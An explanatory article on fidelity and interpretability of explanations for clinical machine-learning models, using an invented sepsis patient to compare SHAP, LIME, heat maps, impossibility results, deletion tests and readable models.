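# Fidelity and human interpretability of explanations in clinical machine learning

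## Two things asked of an explanation of a clinical model

Clinical machine learning models take data about a patient, such as vital signs, blood tests or an X-ray, and output an estimate relevant to the patient's care, often the probability of a disease. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways too complex for anyone to follow directly, so developers accompany the output with an explanation of why the model produced it for that patient. The explanation should have fidelity, meaning that it accurately reports what the model used to reach its output, and interpretability, meaning that the person reading it can understand it and use it correctly. Explanations often have more of one than the other.

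### One output, several explanations

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with a fever and fast breathing. The doctor suspects sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Given her record, a model outputs a 60% probability of sepsis within 24 hours.

Models like this are in commercial use. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that takes up to 22 measurements and outputs a probability of sepsis and one of four risk categories. The test also displays the data that most influenced the result. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, completed its review of the test on 2 April 2024 (FDA, 2024).

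For the invented patient, the explanation might be a table of feature attributions, in which each input receives a number for its contribution to the output:

| Input | Patient's value | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the model's average output | | 35 |
| Lactate | 3.8 mmol/L | +12 |
| Breathing rate | 26 per minute | +8 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 96 mmHg | +6 |
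| Temperature | 38.7 °C | +4 |
| Platelet count | normal | −3 |
| All other inputs | | −2 |
| Output | | 60 |

SHAP gives results in this form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed the method so that the contributions start from a base value, the output the model would give with no information about the patient, and add up to its actual output. Software usually draws them as red and blue bars. In an example from *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis*, the bars lead from a base value of 0.6211 down to 0.002 for a patient at very low risk. One input that lowered the figure was that the patient had received no antibiotics. This reflects what clinicians had already decided as much as the patient's biology, and a reader can notice it only because the attribution lists that input.

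LIME, the other common attribution method, gives a shorter list, and the user sets its length. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, illustrates it with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME gets the weights by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on altered versions of the same case, and they need not add up exactly to the complex model's output.

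Suppose that a second model reads the same patient's chest X-ray and outputs a 60% probability of pneumonia, a frequent source of sepsis. Its explanation is a heat map, which is the X-ray with colour laid over it, red across the lower part of the right lung. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for drawing such maps. The method marks the regions that raise the score for one chosen diagnosis and leaves out those that lower it. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells on some of the networks used in the paper, and it shows where the evidence lay but not what the evidence was. Red over the lower right lung is equally consistent with a patch of infected tissue and a monitoring wire that crosses the same spot.

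Software can also show the doctor similar past cases, such as the ten earlier patients whose records most resemble this patient's, six of whom had sepsis. A related format, the counterfactual, gives a change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, with a normal lactate, the model would have put her risk at 46%.

Finally, the explanation might be two written sentences: "High lactate and rapid breathing are the main reasons for this patient's raised risk. Together with her low blood pressure, they suggest that an infection is impairing her circulation." This is the easiest version to read, but the remark about circulation is a medical inference that goes beyond the table. A model that only maps measurements to a probability may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

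Readers add their own inferences even to a bare table. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, treat every explanation as a combination of evidence from the model and the meaning a person gives to it. The +12 beside lactate is evidence about the model. A doctor who takes it to mean that lactate is causing the patient's sepsis has added a meaning that the number does not support. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns against this causal reading of SHAP values.

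### Fidelity, plausibility, interpretability and usefulness

The standard distinction between accurate and convincing explanations comes from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. It criticizes many papers for conflating the two, and lists half a dozen other names for faithfulness, including fidelity, the usual term in medical work. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for medical imaging by FDA scientists, uses fidelity to mean the agreement between an explanation and the mechanisms the model used.

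Four definitions follow from this literature:

- Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reports what the model used to reach its output.
- Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a clinician would expect or finds convincing, whether or not the model worked that way.
- Interpretability is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation and use it correctly.
- Usefulness is whether people who have the explanation perform a real task better than people who do not.

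Lago and colleagues treat interpretability as part of usefulness. It is better to keep the two separate, because a doctor who has already seen the lactate result can understand the attribution table perfectly and gain nothing from it.

The X-ray shows how an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Suppose that the red patch lies over the letter R, which a radiographer placed in the corner of the film to mark the patient's right side. Any radiologist would reject the letter as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia, but the explanation may still correctly describe what the model did.

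In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of earlier papers that had reported high accuracy. Heat maps of the networks frequently highlighted the side markers, whose style differed between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative collections. When the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, a marker of the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The heat maps therefore had fidelity on this point, and they revealed a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound clinical reason.

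A side marker on an X-ray can help a network predict pneumonia because it reveals where the film came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that networks could identify the source hospital of an X-ray almost perfectly, and that the side markers were especially influential. In their data, 34.2% of films from one hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from another, so knowing the hospital made it much easier to guess whether a film showed pneumonia.

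The written sentences, by contrast, can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the sepsis model's 60% depended mostly on the hour at which staff drew the patient's blood, because at this hospital most patients who have blood tests at night are very ill. The sentences about lactate and circulation would read just as well. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. They point out that this training favours plausibility and does not guarantee fidelity. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, since the reader believes it and acts on reasons the model did not use.

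Perfect fidelity is easy to achieve if the explanation doesn't have to be readable. The Sepsis ImmunoScore is a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. A printout of every branch that a patient's data followed through every tree would describe the calculation completely and exactly, but no doctor could use it at the bedside.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that explains a text model by highlighting random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs that come with highlighted punctuation, so they perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. A medical version would colour random patches of lung when the X-ray model was right and random patches of background when it was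 wrong. Doctors with these maps might well outperform doctors without them. The example is artificial, but the same reasoning applies to any system whose explanations look better when its outputs are correct.

Fidelity is separate from the model's accuracy, because a faithful explanation of a wrong output correctly describes the bad reasons behind it. Fidelity is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will misrepresent some cases, so the sensible aim is to establish where a method is faithful enough for its purpose.

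### Explaining a complex model or using a simple one

For a complex model, all the formats above are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training because nobody can read the model directly. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose structure is simple enough to serve as the explanation. For example, the quick SOFA score (qSOFA), a bedside check for sepsis, has three criteria: breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The invented patient breathes fast and has low blood pressure but is fully alert. Two criteria are enough to flag a patient, so the two she meets fully explain why she is flagged.

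Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that medicine and criminal justice should use models of this kind instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate. Watson and colleagues compared the Sepsis ImmunoScore with the simpler qSOFA across 6,027 patient encounters at seven US hospital sites, and found AUCs for sepsis of 0.82 and 0.67. (The AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) This large gap is poor evidence of how much accuracy a readable model gives up, mainly because qSOFA uses three inputs and the ImmunoScore up to 22. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a complex model with the effect of more information. Several of the researchers also work for the test's manufacturer. A fair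 test would give a simple model the same 22 inputs.

A simple form doesn't guarantee that a model is interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, stops being interpretable once hundreds of inputs contribute. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Researchers had made that claim about attention, a component of neural networks that assigns weights to parts of the input, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights were faithful. Rizzo and colleagues reject the sharp division between inherently interpretable models and others, preferring a continuum along which models become harder to explain. The division remains useful for a short points score, where the explanation is the calculation itself.

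### The clinician and the auditor

Two people may read the explanation of the invented patient's 60%, and they want it for different purposes.

The doctor reads it that night, with a few minutes to decide whether to start antibiotics. She has to judge whether the output makes sense for this patient, and following the model's advice when it is wrong would be over-reliance. She may have information the model lacks, such as that the patient had a seizure an hour earlier. A seizure can raise lactate without any infection, so when she sees the +12 beside lactate, she can treat 60% as too high. To do this, she needs a table short enough to take in at a glance. The table also has to show what actually drove the output, because if lactate had not, her correction would be a mistake.

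The auditor reads it eight months later, perhaps after a complaint, and can spend days on it. At minimum, the auditor needs audit traceability, the ability to reconstruct which model version, inputs and computation produced the output. The records must show which values the software used, because ten of the Sepsis ImmunoScore's 22 inputs are optional, including lactate, and a patient may have several blood pressure readings in one night. Rerunning the same version on the same inputs should then give 60% again. A log that allows this makes the output fully traceable but doesn't explain it. To find out whether the model relied on lactate or on the hour of the blood test, the auditor needs an explanation with high fidelity, probably for many patients, since one odd case could be chance. This explanation can be a long technical document that would be useless to the doctor.

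Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) anticipated much of this contrast in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They hypothesized, subject to experimental testing, that explanation needs vary with the time available, as between a bedside decision and work that may take a reader hours, and with the reader's expertise, as between a clinician and a hospital ethicist or compliance staff. The two readers' needs also overlap, as in the seizure case, so the differences alone do not prove that each reader requires a separate evaluation.

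### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also supplied a scheme for sorting tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who takes part | Example with the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on real tasks | Emergency doctors decide on treatment with or without the attribution table, and researchers compare their decisions |
| Human-grounded | People, often without medical training, on simplified tasks | Volunteers see the patient's values and the table and try to predict the model's output |
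| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program removes lactate from the record and checks whether the output falls |

The last example is an ablation test, which removes an input that an explanation cites and checks whether the model's output changes. Tests without people are cheap and repeatable, but each substitutes a formula for the quality being studied, and someone has to show that the formula tracks that quality. Experiments with doctors measure what matters for care, but they cost the most. Experiments with simplified tasks fall between the two. They allow many participants and tight control, but they are less like clinical work.

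The line between interpretability and usefulness is not always sharp. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, each completed eight structured assessments of whether they could understand SHAP values for a sepsis test. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify an evaluation in which experts do part of a task as application-grounded. Here, though, the clinicians were reading explanations and not treating patients, so the study bears on interpretability. The clinicians also gave their opinions on how useful the values were, but only a comparison of performance can measure usefulness.

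Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg apply this to fidelity and argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility. Better performance by users does not establish fidelity either, as the random highlights show. The main evidence about fidelity therefore comes from tests on the model itself, while experiments with people provide the evidence about interpretability and usefulness.

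The order of testing also matters. Lago and colleagues recommend checking first that a method gives stable explanations for similar images, then that its explanations are plausible, then that they have fidelity, and only then spending clinicians' time on usefulness. This saves money, but fidelity should be tested before plausibility. They describe an explanation that highlights patient information in the background of an image, which has low plausibility but high fidelity because the flawed classifier relies on that information. Under their order, a method that exposed this flaw could be rejected as implausible before anyone had tested its fidelity.

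## Why a simpler explanation can misreport the model

An explanation that a doctor can take in at a glance has to leave out most of what a complex model does. This is harmless if the remaining statements are true on their own, but sometimes they are not. A sepsis model with only two inputs is enough to show the problem. Suppose its output depends on blood pressure and lactate as follows:

| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
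|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 5% | 10% |
| Low blood pressure | 10% | 60% |

Either sign alone adds 5 points to the risk, and the two together add 55. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

### The trade-off in LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues built the conflict between fidelity and interpretability into the formula that defines LIME. For a given patient, the method looks for the explanation g that minimises

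L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

- f is the clinical model, here the table above.
- g is a candidate explanation from a family of simple models, such as short weighted sums.
- π measures how similar an altered record is to the patient's own, so that errors on similar records count for more.
- L measures infidelity. It adds up the squared differences between f and g over LIME's altered versions of the record, each multiplied by its π.
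- Ω measures the complexity of g, for example by counting the inputs that have a nonzero weight.

In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues made the complexity penalty Ω a hard limit, setting it to zero for an explanation with up to K inputs and to infinity for a longer one. The best explanation with up to three inputs never fits worse than the best with up to two, since the third weight could always be zero. Lowering K therefore leaves the error L unchanged or increases it, so a simpler explanation may be less faithful to the model. Ω is only a rough substitute for interpretability because it is calculated without testing whether readers understand the explanation.

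The two-input model allows just four different records. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum starts at −6.25% and adds 27.5 points for high lactate and 27.5 points for low blood pressure:

| Patient | Model | Best weighted sum | Sum with one added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 5% | −6.25% | 5% |
| High lactate only | 10% | 21.25% | 10% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% | 21.25% | 10% |
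| Both signs | 60% | 48.75% | 60% |

The weighted sum is 11.25 points off for every patient, and it predicts a negative risk for the healthiest patients. Its R², the share of variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces, is still about 0.75, which could be mistaken for a good fit. If the sum could use only one input, R² would drop to 0.37.

The version in the last column has one more rule, which adds only one line, and it matches the model exactly. It starts at 5%, adds 5 points for each sign, and adds another 45 if both are present.

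LIME normally gives more weight to records near the patient's own. If π halves with every input that LIME changes, the best weighted sum for the patient with both signs now adds 35 points for each sign. Its error for this patient falls from 11.25 points to 5, while its error for patients with neither sign rises to 20. As π falls off more steeply, the weight on lactate approaches 50. The same model and patient can therefore yield any weight on lactate between 27.5 and 50, depending on how steeply π falls off, which the doctor never sees.

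Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful weighted sum may not exist if the model is strongly non-linear even near the patient. They suggest either estimating each explanation's fidelity and showing the estimate to the user, or switching to a different family of explanations. Adding the rule is an example of the second option.

### Where one more rule is not enough

One rule was enough because the model had one interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) applies the same remedy more generally by assigning credit to groups of inputs. It includes a proof that single-input attributions fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. But the number of possible groups grows quickly. The 22 inputs of the Sepsis ImmunoScore form 231 pairs and 1,540 triples, and a random forest can use any of them.

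Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao defines a function's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. The idea behind the proof is that an explanation which agreed with the model everywhere would be the same function, and so would have the same shortest program. Rudin makes the argument informally, concluding that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

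This limit guarantees only that a simpler explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input, which may be a combination of values that no patient has ever had. It concerns the function and not the software, so a huge neural network that computed the four-cell table would still have an exact, short explanation. It also applies only to explanations of the whole model, and Rao shows that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler. For the patient with both signs, "with a normal lactate, the output would have been 10%" is short and true, though it leaves out almost everything about the model.

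### Shapley values and the doctor's correction

SHAP gets its numbers from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a total among players who produced it jointly. The contribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others have comparison values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The formula gives the average change in the output when j switches from its comparison value to the patient's value, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be switched one at a time.

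Two inputs have only two orderings. The output is 5% for a patient with neither sign and 60% for the patient with both. If lactate switches before blood pressure, it raises the output from 5% to 10%, or 5 percentage points. If it switches after blood pressure, it raises the output from 10% to 60%, or 50 points. Lactate's contribution is the average, 27.5 points. Blood pressure also gets 27.5, so the two contributions add up to the full 55-point rise.

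High lactate adds 5 points for a patient with normal blood pressure and 50 for a patient with low blood pressure. The natural reading of the explanation, "lactate adds 27.5 points", is therefore wrong even for the patient whose record produced it.

The mistake matters if the doctor learns that a seizure may have raised her patient's lactate. If she discounts the lactate by subtracting 27.5 points, she gets 32.5%. The model's output for the same patient with a normal lactate is 10%, and the difference could determine whether she starts antibiotics.

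Lactate's contribution also depends on which patients are used for comparison. SHAP software usually compares a patient with a sample of others. If that sample contained the four kinds of patient in equal numbers, the average output would be 21.25%, and lactate's contribution for the patient with both signs would be 19.4 points. Both 27.5 and 19.4 are correct Shapley values, but a Shapley value is an average over orderings, and it is a mistake to treat it as the effect of changing one input.

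### What the impossibility theorems prove

A toy model might be an unlucky case. However, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in PNAS in 2024, prove that the problem is far more general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output for the comparison patients.
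- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the contribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

The theorem concerns what the model would do if an input were somewhat different, which doctors and auditors often want to know. For example, they may ask whether the predicted risk rises or falls as lactate moves slightly above 3.8. Bilodeau and colleagues treat answering this question as a test with a sensitivity and a specificity, each taken for the least favourable model. They prove that, however the reader interprets the attributions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

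To see why, suppose a model's only input is lactate, and its output is 60% at a lactate of 3.8 and averages 35% for the comparison patients. Completeness then requires lactate's contribution to be +25 percentage points, whether the predicted risk around 3.8 is rising, level or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that with many inputs, too, any contribution can occur with any behaviour near the patient, because changing the model far from the patient can alter the contribution without affecting the model's behaviour nearby.

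Their proof rests on two assumptions. The input must vary continuously around the patient's value, with some comparison patients outside the range in question, though they say an input with more than a few distinct values would also work. The class of possible models must also include functions made of straight pieces, as the class of neural networks of reasonable size does. The four-cell sepsis model meets neither condition, so the theorem does not apply to it, and its 27.5 is misleading simply because it is an average of 5 and 50.

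The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee but does not imply that SHAP misleads half the time on the models hospitals use. To test ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none made up of patient records. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

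There are still reliable ways to learn how a model behaves. Attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the patient's values, correctly describes how the output responds to very small changes. Anyone with access to the model can also change an input and rerun it, as an ablation test does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

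Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that whether an explanation is informative can depend on what the reader already knows about the model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of possible models to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit arbitrary data. Any reduction in complexity, however slight, is enough. SHAP values meet this standard for decision trees with a known maximum depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Developers could therefore make their explanations more informative by disclosing limits on the model's complexity.

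Retraining can also change how an explanation ranks the inputs. Suppose the record also includes base deficit, another blood measurement that tends to rise with lactate. Two training runs on the same data could produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on lactate and the other mostly on base deficit. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that with such correlated inputs, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across retraining, and put every input in order all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

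They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where inputs are interchangeable. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements matter in general, but less useful to an auditor, because the average describes a group of models and only one of them produced the patient's 60%. A faithful ranking can still exist for that model, but it may not hold for the next version.

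### Readable models from the start

These difficulties arise because the explanation and the model are two different functions. With the readable models that Rudin recommends, there is only one. To find a short list of rules, for example, a computer can minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The formula has the same form as LIME's, but its error term compares the simple model with what happened to patients, whereas LIME's compares it with another model. A limit on length can therefore make the predictions less accurate, but it can't make the explanation unfaithful. This is an advantage because developers can measure a loss of accuracy on test data, while a doctor reading a post-hoc explanation can't tell which parts are wrong. The doctor who discounts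 the lactate can read the resulting prediction, 10%, directly from the sepsis rule.

Rudin also argues that readable models often lose only a negligible amount of accuracy, and calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. When the columns of a table have clear meanings and the data are carefully prepared, complex and simple methods tend to perform about equally well. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, but because the team could read its models, it found faults in the data and improved performance significantly. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise to build and that finding the best short one can be computationally hard.

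### What readability costs in accuracy

The usual readable competitor in clinical studies is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. These 2026 results compare its AUC with that of a complex model on the same data:

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after surgery for bleeding around the brain | 0.881 | 0.885 |
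| Critical outcomes after emergency triage | 0.813 | 0.828 |
| Heart scans, first version of the dataset | 0.780 | 0.852 |
| Heart scans, second version | 0.928 | 0.951 |
| Tumour type from gene activity | 0.711 | 0.991 |

The surgery result comes from *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026). The study had 78 patients and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, and the researchers warn against reading the near-tie as equivalence. The triage result, from *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026), is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to 0.040, so the complex model might be no better, or it might correctly rank four more pairs of patients in every hundred. NEWS2, a points score already in clinical use, reached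 0.776 on the same patients. A readable model trained for the task did better, so much of NEWS2's deficit came from using a ready-made score.

The other three rows are from *RAD-TFM* (2026). The gap on the heart scans is three times as large in one version of the dataset as in the other, which is a reason to be cautious about any single figure. The gene data show that the loss can be severe. They also have thousands of inputs, so even a logistic regression on them would hardly be readable.

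Logistic regression misses interactions unless someone adds them, so it is a weak representative of readable models. In the sepsis example, a logistic regression that matched the three lower-risk groups would give patients with both signs a risk of 19%, instead of the true output of 60%. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore recommends classical readable models as the first choice for high-stakes clinical uses, except where complex interactions matter.

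Newer methods can include interactions. *XNNTab* (2025) tests one such method, a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable, on non-clinical tables. On one table, the network scored 0.634 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.638 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 0.224 for logistic regression.

The choice of readable method also affects accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods across 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at classification, which includes most diagnostic tasks. The study did not include black boxes, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead. Its results do imply that a developer who gives up after trying one readable method may overestimate that loss.

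Interpretable models seem to be only modestly less accurate on average in comparisons across several tasks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited margin. More complex models do not always perform better. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3, a large neural network for tables, had an AUC of 0.792 on the intensive-care dataset MIMIC, while XGBoost had 0.819.

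Very short rules can perform much worse, however. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 303 heart disease records and extracted rules expressed in its internal variables, which no clinician could interpret. These rules averaged 0.98 on a score that combines sensitivity and specificity, but translating them into two conditions on ordinary measurements reduced the score to 0.72. On the other five datasets, the translated rules did as well as the internal ones or better, so the loss depends heavily on the problem.

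Some developers choose a complex model even when a simpler one is about as accurate. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* (2025), LASSO, a linear method that drops unhelpful inputs, performed comparably to XGBoost. The researchers chose XGBoost, partly because it handles missing values and interactions, and partly because SHAP could explain its individual predictions. The second reason is weak, since the weights of a short linear model already explain its predictions exactly. Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task, which would at least make such choices visible.

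The case for readable models is much weaker for images. A single pixel has no clinical meaning, so nobody can write a useful points score in terms of pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image analysis, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy, for instance by having them compare an image with stored examples. The results on clinical tables do little to support this claim, because the columns of a table already mean something to a doctor. Showing the stored example that a network matched also does not explain why the network rated the two images as similar.

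### Exact but unreadable

A model can be its own explanation and still defeat its readers. The explainable boosting machine, which *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* (2026) applies to sepsis, is a good example. It computes a score as

constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that captures the interaction of two inputs. The curves and surfaces are the model itself, so their fidelity is perfect. One surface would be enough to capture the interaction between lactate and blood pressure, but with 22 inputs the formula allows 22 curves and 231 surfaces. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can handle at once, and would presumably consider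 253 curves and surfaces too many.

A doctor does not always need to read the whole model. Rudin points out that a set of logical rules can be large overall while the part that applies to any one patient is small. In a decision tree with hundreds of branches, for example, each patient follows a single path. In an additive model, however, every term contributes to every patient's score. Software could show the six largest terms and combine the rest into one figure. The total would still be exact, but a shortcut spread over many small terms would be hidden in the combined figure, and an auditor would have to examine all 253 terms to find it.

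Readability also doesn't make a model correct. In *Beyond Explainability*, a 2026 opinion piece from Santa Clara University, Hackstadt puts rigorous validation ahead of interpretability and notes that some writers prefer a well-validated black box to a less-tested readable model. Validation and interpretability are compatible, since a short model is easier to check. Because doctors could read a pneumonia model, they spotted that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. They might well have missed this among hundreds of terms.

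## Tests of feature attributions and heat maps that need no clinicians

Researchers test the fidelity of post-hoc explanations indirectly because nobody can check them by reading the model. They can delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, scramble the model to see whether the explanation changes, or plant a shortcut in the training data to see whether the explanation reveals it. Developers can run these tests on thousands of cases, but each test can give a wrong result.

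### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

In the table for the woman with suspected sepsis, lactate had the largest contribution, +12 points. An ablation test that gives her a normal lactate lowers the output by 14 points. That is close enough to 12, since a Shapley value is an average and not the effect of one change. But if replacing the hour of her blood test lowered the output by 30 points and the table gave the hour almost no contribution, the table would have left out the main reason for the output.

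Deleting a single pixel from a scan changes almost nothing, so tests of heat maps delete a growing share of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this with a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the scan into patches and rank them by their importance on the heat map.
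2. Delete the top 5% of patches and record the network's confidence.
3. Repeat in steps of 5% until no patches are left.
4. Average the confidence over all the steps.

A faithful map ranks the patches that matter most first, so deleting them in that order lowers the model's confidence early and gives a low average confidence. The insertion test starts from an empty scan and restores the top-ranked patches first, so a high average is good. Deleting patches in random order gives a baseline.

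The program usually has to put something in place of each deleted patch, and the results depend heavily on what it uses. These are the average confidences in the deletion test for random order and for three kinds of heat map:

| Treatment of deleted patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
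| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Cut out of the network's computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every heat map does about as well as random order. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM meant to have higher fidelity, does slightly worse. This is probably because the black was darker than anything in the test scans, so the patched images were unlike any the network was trained on, and its confidence fell whichever patches were missing. Consistent with this, all the scores in the first row are close to one third, which is the confidence a three-class network averages across the classes when its output no longer depends on the scan.

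The option in the last row avoids the problem. This network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches that exchange information, so the program can exclude a patch from the exchange without painting over it. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it is only available for networks with such an exchange.

Tables of patient data have the same difficulty. If a program replaces a patient's lactate with a normal value but leaves her base deficit high, it creates a combination that few real patients have. Leaving the lactate blank may be no better. Doctors tend to order the test when they are worried, so a blank could itself be informative to the model.

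Other choices also affect which method scores best. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.637 against 0.505 for random order. Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead when the researchers counted only the first 30% of deletions, but the margin could be chance. Some methods draw a map for one diagnosis and others draw a single map for the whole computation, so comparing the two kinds directly is unfair. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random order. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a more accurate network.

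### When either sign is enough

Deletion can mislead even when the replacement is realistic. Suppose a second sepsis model outputs 60% for a patient with high lactate, low blood pressure or both, and 5% for a patient with neither. If a patient has both signs, replacing either value with a normal one leaves the output at 60%, because the other sign is enough. Tested one at a time, neither sign seems to matter, although together they account for the entire rise from 5%.

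The earlier two-input model, in which one sign gave 10% and both gave 60%, had the opposite structure. Here are the two models side by side, in percentage points, for a patient with both signs:

| | Earlier model | Either sign is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when lactate is made normal | 50 | 0 |
| Drop when both signs are made normal | 55 | 55 |
| Rise when a patient with neither sign gets high lactate | 5 | 55 |
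| LIME's weight on lactate, if π halves with every changed input | 35 | 18.3 |
| Shapley value of lactate, compared with a patient with neither sign | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both models. For either one, the doctor would see a table that starts at 5%, adds 27.5 percentage points for lactate and 27.5 for blood pressure, and ends at 60%. If she discounts the lactate because of a seizure, the right figure is 10% under the earlier model and 60% under the new one, but she can't tell from the table which applies.

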